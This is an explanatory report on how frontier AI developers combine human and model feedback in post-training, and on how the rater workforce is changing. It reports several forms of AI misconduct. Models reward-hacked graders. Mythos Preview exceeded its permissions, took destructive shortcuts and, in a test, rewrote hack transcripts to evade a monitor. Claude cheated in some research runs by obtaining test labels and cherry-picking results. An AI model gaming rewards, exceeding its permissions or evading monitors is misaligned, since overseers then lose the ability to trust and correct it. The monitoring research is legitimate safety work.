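Anthropic's risk reports, which assess whether its models could cause catastrophic harm, contain more information about training than the introductions to its system cards do. To judge whether a model could sabotage its successors, the company has to explain what access the model has to their training.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes heavy internal use of Claude Opus 4.6 for coding and "data generation". Staff also used the model in training other models, sometimes with a human operator and sometimes without. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes the same uses of Claude Mythos Preview.

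"Data generation" could mean writing prompts, building coding tasks, producing example answers or choosing between two answers, and only the last of these is AI feedback. The April document is more specific about one use. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned by imitating transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned in a similar way from still earlier ones. It could have picked up habits from these transcripts that graders had rewarded in the earlier models.

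Anthropic also uses models to monitor reinforcement learning episodes for reward hacking and other bad behaviour, and uses the same tools to filter supervised fine-tuning data. To see how much the monitoring would miss, the company tested it on reward hacks and on datasets that had made models misbehave in earlier research. The monitoring reliably flagged all the datasets, and flagged about 90% of the reward hacks often enough to class them as a severe problem.

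The monitor didn't reliably catch some hacks. In one, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. In others, the model completed only the part of a task that would earn a grade. When a model supplies the reward, these failures matter most, because the monitor and the grader can miss the same fault.

Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor had caught, to make them harder to detect. When Mythos Preview had one attempt at each transcript, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. When it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, it pushed about 40% of the hacks below the severe level. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against the monitor, so they don't get to practice evading it.

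The monitor's verdicts therefore don't enter the reward, but they can still change training. A filter removes examples directly, and staff may repair a faulty task or add new tasks after reading what the monitor flagged. Reports from people can have the same effect. When early internal users saw Mythos Preview take destructive shortcuts and exceed its permissions, Anthropic added reinforcement learning tasks that penalised such behaviour. Some of these tasks began with the misbehaviour already in the transcript, so the model could learn to admit it.

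The new tasks gave no reward for finishing the job, because such a reward might have taught the model to misbehave more discreetly. Anthropic doesn't explain whether a program, a model or a person determined when the penalty applied. It withheld some passages from the public version to protect its intellectual property.

The clearest evidence about the reward itself comes from Anthropic's account of an error that let Mythos Preview's private reasoning affect its rewards. Anthropic disclosed that the reward code with access to this reasoning sometimes included preference models, its name for reward models. The disclosure confirms that preference models still supplied some of the reward in 2026, but it does not establish how much, or whether they were trained on human labels, AI labels or both.

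Another incident shows that human feedback also continued on a large scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which disclosed that a safety filter had been off on the company's human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models, so the 133 million chats can't be read as a count of preference labels.

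### Claude as the designer of alignment training

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude took on more of the work than any grader does. Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, trained a model and tested the result, then repeated the process. It worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. Of the five jobs in a judgement, Claude chose what to train on and devised ways to tell good behaviour from bad, but researchers had already set the benchmarks that defined success.

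Anthropic measured each method by the share of the "safety gap" it closed. A method that raised a model's benchmark score from 60 to 90 out of 100 would close 75% of the gap to a perfect score. It excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities and forbade Claude to distil its own alignment into the model. A monitoring agent read every proposal before Claude could run it.

The experiment closest to production used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of the company's normal alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the gap and needed just over 2,000 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

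Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. If the company is counting training examples, the production procedure would use about 30 million, a rare clue to the scale of its post-training. But the announcement doesn't define efficiency or separate human from model work in the production examples.

On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. Claude's lead is smaller than these averages suggest, because its best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run.

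The benchmarks are also an incomplete measure of alignment, and Anthropic didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts (2.4%), and Anthropic has seen Claude obtain test labels it shouldn't have had and select its best results. The company says automated post-training could become practical soon. The study is therefore evidence of a plan to automate post-training, but it doesn't show that Claude designed the alignment training of any released model.

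### OpenAI

OpenAI has described its use of model graders in production more openly than Anthropic has. It first described rule-based rewards, which it had used since GPT-4's launch. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method, which OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models.

The researchers gave a model a request together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and had it reason about the policy before answering. A judge model that could also read the policy scored the results, and the researchers kept those that scored well. They then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the examples they had kept, so that it learned to recall the policy without being shown it.

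In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the judge model scored each new answer using the written policy, without seeing the reasoning behind the answer. Nobody had to write or label example answers for this training, but people had written the policy and chosen the model that interpreted it.

This is both a detailed research paper and a statement about production training, which makes it some of the strongest evidence from any closed developer. However, it covers only safety training. An AI judge can supply all of a model's rewards for refusing dangerous requests while the model still learns its conversational style from people.

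For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI replaced training centred on refusals with "safe completions", which reward the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. In the accompanying research paper, the reward is a product:

$$r = h \times s,$$

where $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s$ a score for safety. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0 earns nothing, while a more cautious answer with scores of 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6. Reward models supply both scores, so a mistake about safety can cancel an accurate judgement of helpfulness.

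The GPT-5 system card also describes a reward against sycophancy. OpenAI scored how sycophantic answers were in conversations that resembled real use, and trained on the scores. The card doesn't identify who or what did the scoring. It gives more detail about a grader that OpenAI used to measure factual errors in finished models. People checked a sample of that grader's verdicts and agreed with 75% of them. Outsiders could judge the quality of the rewards much better if they had a similar figure for the graders used in training.

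In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders had seen private reasoning by mistake. It also confirmed that graders had scored part of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. Leaked documents that Cox described in September 2026 show that human contractors were still rating answers.

None of this evidence shows how much OpenAI relies on graders and how much on people. It could be using a grader for nearly every reward and people for a small but influential set of labels, or it could be relying on people for whole areas of the model's behaviour.

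### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes the use of both human and model feedback in a released family of models. It presents using the model itself as central to improving post-training, because the model helped check the quality of data for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. The company also used more computing power for reinforcement learning and relied more on verifiable rewards and generative reward models.

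"Quality control" could cover anything from removing duplicate answers to overruling a rater. The report doesn't explain what happened when the model and a person disagreed.

The section on safety training is more precise. The reward came from a reward model trained on human preferences and from critics, which were models prompted to grade answers against written rubrics. Google calls this combination reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback. These critics supply part of the reward, whereas CriticGPT advised human raters.

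Closed developers have not disclosed how much weight they give each source of scores. For example, a reward model that has learned raters' preference for tidy code might give the buggy median function 0.8 and the working one 0.6, while a critic with a rubric might find the bug and give them 0.2 and 0.9.

| Weight on the human-trained reward model | Buggy function | Working function |
|---|---|---|
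| 90% | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Training favours the buggy function when the reward model has 90% of the weight, and the working function when the weights are equal. The phrase "human and critic feedback" could describe either weighting.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card lists human preference data among the post-training data but gives no quantity. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues shows that Google DeepMind has studied how raters and models can work together. Its raters were recruited for the study, so it can't establish what the company's production raters see on their screens.

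### xAI

xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) contains one of the plainest production statements about model judges. For the release on 17 November 2025, the company trained for style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, qualities that a program can't verify. It used "frontier agentic reasoning models as reward models" to evaluate answers autonomously and at scale.

Model judgement was central to how xAI trained Grok 4.1 to talk to people. xAI calls the judges "agentic", which suggests that they could take several steps before giving a score, perhaps by using tools, but it doesn't list the tools. It also writes that the judges could "iterate on responses", which might mean that they rewrote answers, or only that training repeated the evaluation many times.

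The word "autonomously" in the Grok 4.1 announcement implies that nobody approved each score, but people may still have written the judge models' instructions or supplied the preferences those models learned from. xAI's August 2025 model card for Grok 4 listed human feedback, verifiable rewards and model grading as reinforcement learning techniques. The Grok 4.1 announcement emphasizes model grading but doesn't retract that description.

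During a two-week trial on live traffic, people preferred xAI's Grok 4.1 to the previous model in 64.78% of blind comparisons. It also led a public leaderboard based on human votes. For emotional intelligence, xAI used a benchmark judged by Claude Sonnet 3.7, a rival company's model. The live comparisons are evidence that the new model was more appealing, but they can't separate the effect of the AI judges used in training from that of xAI's other changes.

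xAI doesn't identify the judges or publish their instructions, their agreement with people or the number of human labels. Its disclosures have also arrived late. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, the company launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card or an account of how it had built the model. The statement about reasoning models as judges applies to Grok 4.1, and later versions may use a different arrangement.

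### Meta

Meta released the weights of its Llama models but not their post-training data, so outsiders depend on its reports much as they do with closed developers. Those reports became less informative about human labels over time.

For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta reported that people had made about 1.4 million comparisons under its guidelines. For Llama 3, in 2024, it published the percentage of human comparisons by subject but not the total number. General English made up about 82%, and the rest covered coding, other languages, reasoning and tools.

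The Llama 3 report also acknowledged that models had generated most of the post-training data, so Meta needed to filter it carefully. No other developer's disclosure comes as close to giving a proportion. However, the report's statement doesn't cover how much of the data models judged, and people still compared the models' answers.

The Llama 4 announcement, in April 2025, reported how much fine-tuning data Meta had removed with the help of Llama judges, but gave no count of human comparisons and no breakdown by subject. It also described a final stage of direct preference optimisation without saying who or what labelled the preferences. None of these documents shows what labels Meta has used for the models it has trained since.

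### Whether anyone has to publish the proportions

The EU's AI Act places two documentation duties on developers of general-purpose models, and neither requires them to publish the proportions of human and model labels.

One duty is to keep technical documentation that covers the training methods and main design choices, what the model is meant to optimise, and the type, origin, quantity and filtering of the data. A thorough file might well show how many labels came from people. The developer gives this file to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but the public has no right to read it.

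The other duty is to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, covers every stage of training, including post-training. Developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data from AI models and, in many cases, which models produced it. They give the overall size of the data in broad ranges. For text, one range runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens, so a developer could replace millions of human labels with AI labels and stay in the same range.

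The template was designed largely to help copyright holders and others find out what material went into a model, and it is poorly suited to live grading. A stored preference pair is clearly training data, but it is less clear whether a score counts if a grader gives it during reinforcement learning and the software discards it after an update. A developer could list the model that wrote its synthetic examples and still reveal little about the model that judged them.

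The EU's voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for technical documentation and encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of it, but doesn't require them to.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires reports on new models and on how large developers assess catastrophic risks, but not a breakdown of training labels. Anthropic says in its September card that its compliance framework, which it describes as dealing with systemic risk, covers this law and the EU code. A second California law, Assembly Bill 2013, comes closer to requiring a breakdown, because developers must publish a summary of their training datasets that includes the types of label and whether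 they used synthetic data. A developer can still comply by listing "preference labels" as a type, without revealing how many came from people.

A future rule would have to define the proportion carefully. Suppose a developer buys a million human preference labels and trains a reward model on them. During reinforcement learning, that reward model scores 40 million answers, and a grader with a rubric scores another 10 million.

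| What the developer counts | Human share |
|---|---|
| Every human label and every model score | 2% |
| Direct verdicts only, leaving out the reward model's scores | 9% |
| Rewards from a model that learned from human labels | 80% |

All three figures are accurate, so a developer could publish 80% to appear careful or 2% to advertise its automation. A useful rule would require developers to report, for each stage of training, how many answers people judged, how many answers models judged, and how many model verdicts people checked.

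### Disclosures by developer

The table lists the main disclosures. The date is that of the disclosure, since the practice itself may be older.

| Developer | Practice | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Contractors select preferences, evaluate safety and test models adversarially | Production statement | September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude models generate data for training | Production statement | February and April 2026 |
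| Anthropic | Automated monitors check reinforcement learning and filter fine-tuning data | Production statement | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Preference models supply some rewards | Incident report | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | People converse with models on feedback platforms | Incident report | August 2026 |
| Anthropic | A model designs alignment training | Research study | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Critics help human raters | Stated plan | June 2024 |
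| OpenAI | Models check answers against safety rules | Research paper and production statement | 2024 |
| OpenAI | A judge that reads the safety policy rewards o-series models | Research paper and production statement | December 2024 |
| OpenAI | Graders score part of GPT-5.4's training | Incident report | May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Contractors rate answers to real conversations | Workers' testimony and leaked documents | September 2026 |
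| Google DeepMind | Gemini helps with quality control; critics and a human-trained reward model supply safety rewards | Production statement | 2025 |
| xAI | Human feedback, verifiable rewards and model grading train Grok 4 | Production statement | August 2025 |
| xAI | Reasoning models judge Grok 4.1's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment | Production statement | November 2025 |
| Meta | People compare and edit answers that models wrote | Production statement | July 2024 |
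| Meta | Llama judges filter fine-tuning data | Production statement | April 2025 |

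## How much human rating has been replaced

Closed developers don't publish the proportions of human and model labels, so outsiders have to estimate how far models have displaced human raters from headcounts, revenue and layoffs. These figures can point in opposite directions, because "replacement" can mean at least four things:

- models give a larger share of the verdicts
- models write a larger share of the criteria
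- developers spend less on people
- fewer people do the work

### One project measured four ways

Suppose experts write 10 criteria for each of 1,000 prompts, or 10,000 in all. In each of 20 training passes over the prompts, the policy writes 16 answers to each one. A grader model checks each answer against all 10 criteria for its prompt, giving 1,000 × 16 × 20 × 10 verdicts, or 3.2 million. If each criterion and each verdict counts as one judgement, people make about 0.3% of the judgements, though they write all the criteria the grader applies.

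Suppose each prompt's criteria take an expert an hour, at $100 an hour, so the criteria for 1,000 prompts cost $100,000. At one cent per verdict, which is probably an overestimate, the grader's 3.2 million verdicts cost $32,000. People would still receive 76% of the money.

The effect on employment depends on what the developer did before. If it had paid 100 general raters $20 an hour for a 40-hour week, it would have spent $80,000. The experts' 1,000 hours are a week's work for 25 people, so in that case the developer now employs 75% fewer people but spends 25% more on pay in total.

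| Meaning of replacement | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | The grader gives all 3.2 million |
| Criteria | People write all 10,000 |
| Spending | People receive $100,000, up from $80,000 |
| People employed | 25 experts work for a week, down from 100 general raters |

The human share of judgements is the easiest of these figures to misread. If the developer trained for 40 passes instead of 20, that share would halve to 0.16%, though the experts would have done the same work.

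### The argument for replacement

The claim that AI feedback has replaced human rating needs four premises:

1. Models give most of the verdicts used in training.
2. People would otherwise have given those verdicts.
3. The models' verdicts are good enough that human ones add little.
4. Developers have therefore cut back on human judgement.

Models give most of the verdicts in a long reinforcement learning run with a grader, and their share has grown since InstructGPT, whose contractors ranked between 132,000 and 297,000 answers while its reward model scored 256,000. But the human share can shrink without any rater losing work, just because reinforcement learning has grown. If a developer kept buying 250,000 human ratings while the number of answers scored by models rose from 250,000 to 25 million, the human share would fall from 50% to about 1%.

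It is much less likely that people would otherwise have given those verdicts. At one minute each, the 3.2 million verdicts in the example would take about 53,000 hours, or 27 working years. At $20 an hour, that would cost a little over $1 million, which a large developer could afford. The obstacle is time, because the policy's outputs must be scored before its next update and human labels tend to arrive in weekly batches. Before graders, a reward model would have done this scoring, so most live grading replaces another model's work.

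Stored preference labels are different, because people really did produce them. Contractors could have supplied the labels that Anthropic and Ai2 got from models.

The evidence on quality is mixed, and the third premise may hold for some tasks, such as judging summaries, and fail for others.

Outsiders can more easily check whether developers have cut back on human raters, because contractors talk to reporters and the companies that employ them seek investment.

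### 133 million exchanges at Anthropic

The largest disclosed figure for human involvement comes from Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with models on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 2,660 per person over eleven months, or about eight a day. Anthropic was measuring a lapse in its safety filters, so it had no reason to count labels.

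An exchange is only a message and a reply. The number of preference labels it yields depends on what the contractor was doing, as some invented cases illustrate.

| What the contractor does | Exchanges | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chats for ten turns, choosing between two replies each time | 10 | 10 |
| Chats for ten turns, then compares two final answers | 10 | 1 |
| Spends ten turns trying to provoke a dangerous answer | 10 | 0 |
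| Ranks four stored answers without chatting | 0 | 6 |

Anthropic's search for misuse confirms that people used the platforms for more than rating. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message that people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk for biological harm. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure, 378 from deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers, and only 62 from anything else. Such testers ask about dangerous biology on purpose, so these proportions don't apply to the other conversations.

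The figure still indicates scale. If only one exchange in a hundred led to a preference label, the platforms would have produced 1.33 million labels, close to the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta reported for Llama 2. Some of the 50,000 people may have done very little, and some may have consulted a chatbot without saying so. But more than three years after introducing Constitutional AI in 2022, Anthropic was still giving tens of thousands of people access to platforms built for human feedback. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from December 2025, lists both human annotation and synthetic data generation among the company's sources of data.

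There is no comparable count for an earlier year, so the number of people could have been rising or falling. Anthropic also has not disclosed how many verdicts its models produced over the same period.

### Layoffs among general raters

The best-known evidence that raters are losing their jobs to automation concerns Google. In August 2025, more than 200 contractors who evaluated and rewrote answers for products such as Gemini were laid off without warning, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), which summarises a WIRED investigation. Most worked through GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns.

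At least some of GlobalLogic's raters were producing ordinary preference labels. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes an account of one worker's routine. She saw a prompt and two responses, chose the one that best followed the guidelines, and rated it for any violations. Some prompts came from users and others were synthetic, so a model could already have been choosing some of what raters judged.

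Internal documents reviewed by WIRED indicated that GlobalLogic was developing a system to automate rating, and some workers feared that they were training their replacement. The documents are good evidence that the company intended to automate rating, but the system was still in development and not yet doing raters' work, and the layoffs had other possible causes. Andrew Lauzon, who received his termination email on 15 August, was told only that the project was ramping down. Many workers attributed the layoffs to their complaints about pay and conditions, and at least two filed charges of retaliation with the US National Labor Relations Board.

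The cuts were also small relative to the workforce. Google began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees or professional experience in 2023, and GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 of them. If everyone who lost a job in August was a super rater and the team was at its largest, it shrank by about a tenth. According to employees cited by HR Grapevine (2025), GlobalLogic regularly cut staff while hiring new people. A count of dismissals alone can't establish that the number of raters fell. Google responded that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions.

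xAI made a much deeper cut a month later. On the evening of Friday 12 September, it told at least 500 members of its data annotation team that they were losing their jobs, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. The team was the company's largest. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* puts it at 1,500 people before the cut and about 1,000 afterwards. Both outlets rely on reporting by Business Insider.

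The night before the layoffs, xAI had asked the team to take tests in subjects such as coding, finance and medicine. It described the layoffs as a move from general to specialist tutors. Two months later, it announced that reasoning models had judged Grok 4.1's style, personality and helpfulness, qualities that a general tutor could also judge. The timing suggests that models took over some of the tutors' work, although xAI didn't connect the layoffs to its use of models.

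xAI's explanation would mean that experts replaced generalists. Its plan to expand the specialist team tenfold is not evidence that this happened, however. Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reports that the company had paused specialist hiring by June 2026. That report is unconfirmed, but if it is right, xAI may have ended up with fewer tutors of both kinds.

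### The market for professionals

While these companies were cutting general raters, others were hiring lawyers, doctors and writers to describe what good work in their fields requires. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total for this, because no program can test a financial analysis or an advertisement the way it can test code.

Katya (a pseudonym) was one of those professionals, a writer who had lost most of her content-marketing work to AI. She answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, which led her to Mercor, a company that sells training data. An AI interviewer called Melvin questioned her about her CV. She then joined several hundred people who were writing requests a user might make, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.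 The project stopped two days after she began, and Mercor soon cancelled it.

Within a few weeks, she moved from writing criteria to her next project, judging real conversations between users and a chatbot on qualities such as tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions. If a company counted her only as an "expert", readers could not tell which kind of work it had paid for.

Pay varies widely. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that platforms are recruiting professionals at $100 an hour or more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys.

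| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Rating for Google through a subcontractor, 2025 | $18–22 |
| Rating for Google as a direct GlobalLogic employee, 2025 | $28–32 |
| The copywriting advertisement that led to Mercor | From $45 |
| Specialised professional work, 2026 | $100 or more |
| Legal work, 2026 | Up to $400 |

A developer that moved a fixed budget from raters at $30 an hour to attorneys at $400 would buy about a thirteenth as many hours. Employment could therefore fall steeply even if models took over none of the judging.

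The most detailed account of spending comes from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarises in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly took in 4.16 billion yuan in half a year, more than in all of last year"). Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and about two-thirds of it went to contractors.

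At those proportions, contractors would have received about $409 million in six months, or $2.3 million a day. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story from August, reports that Mercor was by then paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. The two figures are compatible because Mercor was growing quickly. Its annualized June revenue was $2 billion, and two-thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day.

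Most of these people can't be working full-time at the advertised rates. Mercor told 凤凰网's source that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. At $4 million a day, pay averages about $930 per person per week, or nine hours at $100 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes people with full-time jobs elsewhere, laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

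In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and had more than five million experts in its network. The 30,000 who work in a given week are 0.6% of that network. Foody also wrote that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employees' salaries. Those salaries exclude the contractors who produce the data and receive most of Mercor's revenue, so the comparison doesn't show that models now do most of the work.

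Mercor's growth is strong evidence that frontier developers still buy human judgement. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services, so the total market is larger. But the revenue figures don't separate preference labels from rubrics, example answers or tests of finished models. Developers could have cut spending on preference labels to almost nothing while their payments to Mercor rose.

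With rubrics in particular, spending on people grows with the number of model verdicts. In the worked example, each hour of an expert's time set the criteria for 3,200 verdicts. If all of a day's $4 million went to such hours at $100 each, it would pay for 40,000 rubrics, enough for 128 million model verdicts. The human share of the judgements would be as small as before, but the developer would have to pay more people to get more verdicts.

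This market still includes general rating. On 30 November 2026, the science writer John Horgan published a recruiting email from Mercor in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026). It invited him to join a network of generalists who write prompts and reference answers and grade models' general reasoning. One email doesn't show how many such jobs exist, but it suggests that developers still want generalists as well as specialists.

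According to 茄子, some researchers think that reinforcement learning environments, which simulate workplace software, could also replace human feedback in some settings. Mercor is preparing for this possibility, and in July it agreed to buy Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. A program can then check whether an agent has, for instance, filed an invoice correctly, but someone still has to define what counts as correct. Mercor, which has a large financial stake in demand for experts, maintains that they are irreplaceable in difficult fields such as law.

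### Instruction data and preference data

How much human rating has been replaced varies widely by kind of data. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* that synthetic data "has largely won" for instruction data, the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, but his verdict for preference data is "mixed". In evaluation, models can score answers cheaply, but benchmarks and their answer keys still depend on people.

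Meta's move away from handwritten answers after Llama 2 fits that assessment. Lambert dates the wider change to GPT-4. Earlier models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, were not reliable enough to write or judge training data. Since GPT-4, strong models have written better answers at scale than most human writers.

Preference data has followed the same course only in part, even though a model that can write a good answer can usually also judge one. Lambert writes that AI feedback became "the default" after some early doubts, and that academic studies find it performs about as well as human feedback. But the leading developers still use human preference data and guard it as an advantage over competitors. Lambert suggests that people contribute most at the frontier, where they start progress that synthetic data then extends.

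These are an expert's impressions of an industry that publishes few figures, but they explain how open researchers can find human labels unnecessary while the largest companies keep paying for them. Open developers can usually learn from a stronger model, whereas the company that owns the strongest model can get better judgments only from people.

### Whether human preferences are now marginal

A sceptic could answer that the leading developers no longer need people for that purpose either. Lambert describes a method called on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has been given a hint. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used this method to train Composer 2.5. A judge model checked the agent's attempts against a list of common bugs and inserted a hint wherever it found one. The agent then learned to do unaided what it would have done with the hint. The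 process needs neither a stronger teacher model nor people to compare answers.

The sceptic can add several points. Model labels are far cheaper than human ones. Developers are moving computing power towards tasks that programs can check, leaving preference ratings for matters such as tone. Open-weight developers such as Ai2 and DeepSeek seem to use very little human help even for those. Some labels sold to developers as human come from chatbots. Professionals now earn much of their money by writing criteria, so rising payments to them don't show that developers value their preferences.

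This is good evidence that human preferences are a small share of the training signal, but weaker evidence that they have little influence. In the RLTHF experiment, people labelled only 6% of the dialogue pairs, yet the resulting policy did much better than one trained on model labels alone. A developer that sends only its hardest cases to people may still depend on their labels, even though those labels are a tiny share of the total.

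The open-weight examples also leave out the human ratings behind their judges. GPT-4o, which labelled preference pairs for Tülu 3, was itself trained on human feedback. A developer that uses it as a judge avoids paying raters because OpenAI has already paid them. If every developer stopped collecting human preferences, the judges' ratings would still reflect what people preferred years earlier, and might favour bulleted lists and cheerful openings long after users had tired of them.

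Developers can also get fresh preferences from their users instead of paid raters. Lambert suggests that leading developers may value their human data partly for the prompts users send and the feedback implicit in how they respond. For example, a user who rewrites a request three times, or copies an answer and leaves, has indicated an opinion of the response. A company with hundreds of millions of users could let most of its raters go and still learn from human preferences every day, while a rival without those users would have to keep hiring raters.
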